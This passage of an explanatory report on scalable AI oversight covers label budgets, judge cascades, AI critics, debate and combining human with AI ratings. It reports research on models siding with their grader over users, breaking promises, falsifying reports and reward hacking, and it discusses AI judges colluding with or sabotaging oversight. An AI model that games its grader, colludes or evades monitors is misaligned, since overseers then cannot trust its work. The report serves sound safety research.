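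Ye and Benton tried to make the expert's feedback more useful by choosing which stories the rubrics were written from. They compared random selection with choosing the stories where the judge's repeated scores varied most, and with choosing those where the judge and expert disagreed most. Neither alternative improved the judge's agreement with the expert. Results differed more between two rubrics written from the same stories than between the averages for the selection methods.

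This was a narrow test. A rubric used only about ten stories from a pool of around 100, so luck in how the expert worded the rubric could have hidden any benefit from choosing better stories. Ye and Benton also did not test whether choosing stories helps with fine-tuning, which uses thousands of verdicts.

Asghari and colleagues found a clear benefit in a setting with far more labels. Their judge had 100 small add-on networks, each predicting which answer a person would prefer. For every request, the language model wrote 16 answers, and the method chose the pair on which the networks disagreed most. When the request was to classify a comment's tone, comparing "positive" with "Neutral" showed the judge which answer was right, whereas comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would have taught it almost nothing.

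Selection by disagreement can also do worse than random choice, as it did on some tasks when Christiano and colleagues used a simpler version with fewer networks. It misses mistakes that all the networks share, so some of the decisions to review should still be chosen at random.

### A few careful labels or many cheap ones

A developer can also combine careful labels with cheap, weak ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked how to divide a fixed budget between the two. They priced a careful label at 1 unit and a weak one at 0.1. In the running example, that would mean 100 dollars for an hour's review and 10 dollars for a six-minute one.

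The tasks were questions with two possible answers, such as whether a proposed ending to a passage was correct. A small model with 500 million parameters supplied the weak labels, and the datasets' official answers served as the careful labels. Mallen and Belrose trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the weak labels and then on the careful ones. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks.

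| Budget in units | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | all |
| 65 | 70% | all |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | none |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. With a budget of up to about 64 units, the developer should buy only weak labels, because a few dozen careful ones are not enough to teach the model the task. Between about 256 and 1,024 units, a mixture works best. Weak labels first move the model in roughly the right direction, until their errors prevent further progress, and careful labels then correct it. Above about 1,024 units, the developer can buy enough careful labels to do without weak ones. These boundaries are approximate, since the best choice in the table at 1,025 units still includes some weak labels.

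With a budget of 257 units, the best mixture is roughly 135 careful labels and 1,200 weak ones, which would cost $25,700 in the running example. Weak labels became less useful relative to careful ones as the budget grew, and changing the price of weak labels made little difference to this pattern. When a more capable model supplied the weak labels, they were good enough on their own across a wider range of budgets.

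The researchers also tried using the careful labels on the questions where the model's predictions were least certain. At 257 units this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error, and at 1,025 units it made no difference. Including two example questions and their answers in the model's instructions helped more, raising accuracy by up to five points.

Careful labels worked better on a larger model. On a test of general knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 of them did not reliably bring out the knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter model, but they brought out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, ten careful labels were enough for 92% accuracy. Mallen and Belrose treat the GPT-4o mini result as weak evidence, since OpenAI's own training or its fine-tuning service may have made the task unusually easy for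 the model.

The trend supports Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of more capable models should buy fewer labels and spend more on each. A large model has already learned a lot about permission checks and export functions, so it may need only a few examples to learn what the company cares about. More cheap labels would then mostly repeat what it has learned, while a careful one could correct a mistake that every quick reviewer makes. The success of written critiques also fits this suggestion, because they make each label more informative at a small extra cost.

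Mallen and Belrose tested models that classify fixed questions, so their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. There, a policy could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and a consistent error in the weak labels could do more damage. Their tests were also not precise enough to study accuracy above 99%, which a judge would need to catch rare and dangerous faults. At that level, careful labels might matter more because they settle unusual cases, or less if the model has already learned the task well.

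### When the cheap judge should ask for help

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends using AI judges because careful oversight is too expensive to apply to everything an AI system does. Their main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that they are less accurate than the careful oversight they replace and usually less capable than the systems they judge. To address this, the paper proposes that a judge should recognise when it is unsure and pass the decision to something more reliable.

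This leads to a chain of judges, in which a very cheap filter checks every decision and flags anything that might be harmful, even if most of its warnings are false. Slower judges then examine the flagged decisions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 code changes are dangerous. The filter flags 1,000 changes, including 95 of the dangerous ones. A better AI judge narrows these to 200, including 90 of the dangerous ones, so people never see the other ten. At an hour each, human review of those 200 costs 20,000 dollars, instead of 1 million dollars for all 10,000.

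This approach depends on judges recognising when they are uncertain, and DeepMind notes that language models are unreliable at reporting their uncertainty. A judge is also most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar situations, where it is needed most. The AI system might even look for harmful actions that the judge will confidently approve, and those actions would never reach the more careful judges.

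An AI judge could also deliberately ignore bad behaviour by the system it checks. DeepMind suggests using as the judge a model from the previous generation, which developers have already aligned, or one too limited to coordinate with the newer system. The judge would have to ignore a fault almost every time, because training will probably still discourage the behaviour if the judge objects even half the time. Developers can therefore test the judge with known faults, for example by deleting the permission check from some ordinary code changes and seeing whether it objects. The altered changes must look like real ones, or the judge could behave well only during the test.

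An agent that scores well after training may have improved, or it may have learned to hide its faults from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore advises developers to check the result with methods they did not use in training. For this check, they could use careful reviews that were left out of the judge's training data.

### Learning to side with the grader

Training against any judge might teach a model the more general habit of working out what the judge will reward and doing that, even when its developers want something else. This habit is hard to detect because the judge usually rewards what the developers want. A coding agent that optimizes for passing its tests and one that optimizes for good code will often produce the same program.

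In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows the grader's preferences or the users' by changing what it believes those preferences are. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. In one set, the automatic grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and in the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code the two copies wrote. If each copy used the quotation marks it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

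The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The increase was strong on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

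They then tested whether the model would choose honesty or finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete the work. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
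|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, including that later versions learn more from the documents, and found that none explained the results well.

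Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In one coding test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b tended to follow the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version that had learned to exploit its rewards did so by 86. The same kind of training raised the figure for another open model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

These experiments did not use reward models trained on careful human verdicts, so they do not show how strong the effect would be with such models. But they suggest a problem that better labels might not solve. If an agent has learned to follow its grader, correcting the grader's mistakes will improve the agent's behaviour when it expects to be graded. The agent may behave differently if it believes that nobody is checking or that the grader now rewards something else.

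## Giving the human reviewer AI help

A cheaper judge still has to learn from careful verdicts, each of which takes a reviewer an hour in the running example. AI help can shorten the review or let the reviewer check more in the same time.

Suppose an AI critic first reads the change to the export function and lists six possible faults. The reviewer needs five minutes to check each one, so the review takes half an hour and costs 50 dollars. Suppose the list includes a fault such as the missing permission check 80% of the time, and that when it does, the reviewer recognises the fault as real 95% of the time. The review then catches 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of such faults. The unaided reviewer in the earlier example caught 71% in an hour and would catch 53% in half an hour.

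A developer could use this gain to cut the cost of 100,000 reviews from $10 million to $5 million. Or the reviewer could spend the other half-hour searching without the list. If the two searches are independent, the reviewer would catch 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.53 = 89% of the faults in the full hour.

The gain depends on both the critic and the reviewer. If the critic lists the fault only half the time, a reviewer who checks its list catches the fault 48% of the time, which is worse than half an hour of unaided searching. If the list makes the reviewer feel finished, and the second half-hour is only half as effective, the full hour catches 82% of faults instead of 89%.

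### Pointing out faults

In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write criticisms of a summary for a person to check (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), did the same for computer code. To get training examples, people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

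The human reviewer's contribution was therefore mostly to remove false alarms. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but the combined team did not outperform the AI. A critic that lists more possible faults tends to find more real ones but also to invent more. Checking ten invented faults at five minutes each would use up most of the hour. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had a related weakness, which was to list an objection serious enough to reject a paper alongside many minor ones.

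### Judging the parts

A reviewer can also judge a large piece of work part by part, if an AI system produces it that way. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-3 summarise short sections of a book, then summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People judged single steps, so they did not have to read the book. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours to read, while a 1,000-word section takes four minutes.

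The resulting summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written summaries for only about 5% of books. Splitting also runs into the composition problem, because someone who has read only chapter two can't tell that its summary leaves out a clue to the murder in chapter thirty.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed amplification, a training method based on splitting questions. A person divides a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of the improved system for harder questions. If each question splits into ten, one answer can draw on 1,000 small pieces of work after three rounds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes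 that the person initially has to do the work of combining the answers. It also describes a similar proposal, recursive reward modelling, in which developers use human feedback to train separate agents for the simpler subproblems.

Recent experiments suggest that splitting a question into subtasks helps much more with some kinds of judgment than others. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide questions into subtasks and answer each one. People then answered the subtasks on which the model was less than 80% confident, and the model combined the answers. On questions that the model found hard, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points for reading long texts and 10 for looking up facts. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think this is because the subtasks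 covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Each set contributed at most about 30 questions, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

### Two AIs and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The debaters take turns making points and rebutting each other, then the judge picks a winner. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

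Debate could save a reviewer a lot of time by narrowing a disagreement to a small question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI writes a large code change and a second looks for flaws. The second argues that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing the calculation, so the second disputes what one library function does. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The reviewer can settle this by looking up which version the company runs, without reading the rest of the change.

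In theory the judge has to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a debate about a computation made up of *s* simple logical steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge needs to read at most

*log₂ s + 3*

bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. The first term identifies the disputed step, and the other three bits are its result and its two inputs. For a computation with a million steps, this comes to about 23 bits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) adds that debaters can rely on their own predictions of human judgment as they prepare their arguments, so training uses human time only when the judge checks something.

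### Arguments too long to check

The 23-bit result assumes debaters of unlimited ability, who can always find the wrong step, but real debaters might miss it. A dishonest debater could defend the export function with 200 claims about different parts of the program, each plausible and hard to check. The honest debater may know that something is wrong but be unable to find the false claim and show it to the judge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

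In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate that shifts the job of finding errors to the debater who gives the answer. This debater, the prover, splits its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to choose a probability that is wrong and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find an error, the estimator wins, so an argument that nobody can check fails.

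Some true arguments also fail. If an argument needs all 200 of its claims to be true, and the estimator gives each an independent 99% chance, the chance that they all hold is 13%. The method therefore works only when the prover can support its answer with an argument that survives small errors in its parts.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler method for the same kinds of problem. In their main example, an AI must show that most published papers on a subject support some assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and the AI lists 66 as supporting it. If the assumption lacks a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are listed wrongly. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. But if the AI lists only 50 papers, a single wrong one could overturn the majority, and the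 opponent might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the opponent can win by showing that the argument is this fragile.

Each claim about a paper may itself need splitting into smaller claims. After three levels, the chance of exposing a lie in one debate is about 1 in 64, so a 95% chance of catching it takes about 190 debates. In each debate, the human judge rules on one of the nearly one million small claims at the third level. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats people purely as a source of verdicts can do fundamentally better.

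### What happens when people judge debates

Early experiments with human judges gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate can beat a single adviser when the debaters can quote from a passage the judge cannot see. Two newer studies tested whether debate can correct people who start with false beliefs.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater made three arguments of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

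In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants were sceptical of mainstream science on the subject. They could question the debaters, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. In both studies, other sessions used a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

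| Study | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped in both studies, but the judges were still often wrong. In the study by Carro and colleagues, they ended up only about eight percentage points more accurate than a coin toss. They were right more often when they were confident. After a debate, 75% of judgments made with at least 85% confidence were correct, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. When several judges' votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not help. AI judges did not benefit from debate as consistently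 as people did.

Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, which would cost about 18 dollars at the running example's price. Debate was particularly good at protecting correct beliefs. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

But an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. In practice, a reviewer would more likely have an assistant that gives its best answer and is usually right, so debate would have to improve on that assistant.

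### When help strengthens a wrong belief

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic situation in *Confirmation bias*. Their participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. The questions covered law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each had two possible answers, and the AI answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave a first answer, talked to the AI for as long as they liked, and could then change it. Before the conversation, half of them also read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer, as in a very short debate. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

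In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw the AI's answer and reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research, such as what a particular Lojban word means. Another ten people did the research without seeing anything from the AI.

| Study | Condition | Accuracy |
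|---|---|---|
| First | Before talking to the AI | 55% |
| First | After talking to the AI | 69% |
| First | After reading both arguments and talking to the AI | 73% |
| Second | AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| Second | AI's answer, research questions and online research | 73% |
| Second | Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Both | The AI's own answer | 75% |

No group did better than someone who accepted the AI's answer every time. The two arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but they did help when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help. Recchia and colleagues also examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the AI had first answered wrongly. In 40 of them, people had caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A more consistent or more deceptive AI would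 give them fewer chances to do this. In another 20, the AI gave the right answer this time.

In the second study, the list of research questions made the first 67 participants slightly less accurate. Those with the list scored 72% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance would not easily explain. The other 39 participants showed no such effect. They got a $15 bonus for each correct answer and did not have to keep checking the AI's claims once they had reached a conclusion. The quality of the list may also have mattered, because experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help.

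More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including those who could earn the bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants who found that one of the AI's claims was true may have taken this as support for its whole answer. Two of the ten people who never saw the AI's answer scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who did. But two others scored only 50% and 58%, and with scores this varied, ten people are too few to show that people do better without the AI.

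Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well mainly by relying on their own knowledge when they had it and accepting the model's answer otherwise. That strategy works less well as models come to know everything the person knows.

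### Combining human and AI ratings

Reviewers can also collect AI and human judgments separately and choose which to use for each case. Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater that could search the web correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

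People were about 11 points better on the cases they decided, but they decided only 15% of cases, so the overall gain was just 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

They then gave people different kinds of AI help with the uncertain cases. Only showing search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. This raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on cases the AI got right but fell on those it got wrong. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of people who had seen only the evidence gave overall accuracy of 91.3%.

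In a later round, after the raters had had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. Combining human and AI verdicts still worked.

Jain and colleagues expect human raters to remain important even if AI raters become more accurate overall. People may still notice errors that AI systems miss, and a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the process. They also argue that AI systems cannot determine what people value without asking them, because human values keep changing.

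Their results have been hard to repeat on other tasks. When Xu and colleagues combined human and AI answers to a wider range of questions, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those questions.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The groups and the model made different enough mistakes that someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time. None of the methods the researchers tried came close to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of task and method, even the best rule for choosing between the people and the model did 0.3 points worse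 on average than using the more accurate of the two.

AI help also made people worse at catching the AI's errors. When people saw three possible answers from Claude, with reasons, their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions that Claude got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Claude would make about 347 mistakes in 1,000 questions. People would correct about 127 of them without help and 71 with it. The answers were in random order, and people could not see which one Claude preferred. A method that split questions into subtasks had a similar effect. With either kind of help, people also approved more of the unsafe plans.

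Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to these conditions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The drop still fits the results of Recchia and colleagues. An overseer who adopts the assistant's mistakes adds little to the assistant's verdict, even if the overseer's average accuracy improves. The researchers suggest asking people for their own judgment before they see any advice, or showing them only the evidence. For the export function, the reviewer could write down their own concerns before opening the critic's list.

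### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert to answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial judgments to measure an AI system's accuracy.

Their method applies to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether the answer in their field is correct. A yes identifies the right answer, and a no rules out one wrong answer. The specialist can judge this without seeing the AI's answer, and so without deferring to it.

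Suppose there are *K* possible answers, and *q* is the share of ruled-out cases in which the AI avoided the wrong answer that the specialist identified. The AI's estimated accuracy is

*(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)*

With four possible answers and *q* = 0.9, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The formula works because each question has three wrong answers and the specialist rules out one of them at random. When the AI is wrong, it therefore gives the ruled-out answer a third of the time. If the AI gives the ruled-out answer on 10% of questions, it must be wrong on about 30%.

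These labels carry less information than full answers. To get an equally precise estimate, the developer needs

*1 + (K − 2) / A*

times as many of them, where *A* is the AI's accuracy. In this example that is 3.9 times as many, so about 1,540 ruled-out answers replace 400 full ones. If a full answer takes an hour and ruling one out takes ten minutes, the cost falls from 400 hours to 257. With ten possible answers, the developer would need 12.4 times as many labels, and the method would cost more than it saved.

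Yin and colleagues also used these estimates to improve AI agents automatically, and the agents' performance rose. The specialists have to be reliable, because with four possible answers, an error of one percentage point in *q* becomes an error of three points in the estimated accuracy. The method is harder to apply to the export function. A security expert may rule out a missing permission check, and a database expert may rule out a slow query, but a code change can also fail in ways that no specialist's field covers.

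### An overseer that costs far more than the agent

Oversight by a person with AI assistants can be very expensive, but Christiano argues that this need not make the AI agent expensive to run. He imagines spending several hours evaluating a decision that the agent made in a minute, and asking hundreds of questions to AI assistants as capable as the agent. As in counterfactual oversight, the developer does this only for a few randomly chosen decisions and uses the verdicts for training.

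Suppose the agent makes a code change for one dollar of computing. An assisted review costs 500 dollars: 400 dollars for four hours of a person's time, and 100 dollars for 1,000 questions to AI assistants at ten cents each. The review therefore costs 500 times as much as the change. But if the developer reviews only 1,000 changes out of 10 million, the reviews cost 500,000 dollars, which adds 5% to the 10 million dollars spent on the changes.

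Christiano describes a way to train on so few reviews. Every change earns a cheap reward *R*, such as 1 for passing the tests. If the developer reviews a share *ε* of changes, each reviewed change also earns a correction of

*(A − R) / ε*

where *A* is the careful rating. Suppose a change passes the tests but has lost its permission check, so that *R* = 1 and *A* = 0. With *ε* at 1 in 10,000, the correction is −10,000 if the change is reviewed. The average reward for such a change is 1 − 10,000/10,000 = 0, which matches the careful rating.

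The average reward is correct, but a single reward of −9,999 could make training very unstable. Christiano therefore suggests replacing *R* with the score of a model trained to predict *A*. The better the model predicts the careful rating, the smaller the corrections and the fewer reviews the developer needs. He expects the number of reviews to depend on how hard people's preferences are to learn, not on how hard the agent's task is. In that case, oversight would become a smaller share of the total cost as AI systems took on harder work. He considers this a realistic goal but has not proved it is achievable. He also thinks an aligned system that cost 10% more, or even twice as much, might still be good enough.

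The argument works only if the assisted overseer's rating reflects everything the agent can tell about whether its decision is good. This is more plausible when the assistants are as capable as the agent. But if they miss the same things the agent misses, their answers to 1,000 questions may only make the overseer more confident in a wrong verdict, as online research did for the freelancers.

Random reviews also remain a poor way to find rare faults, however good each review is, and they cannot replace approval before a risky action.
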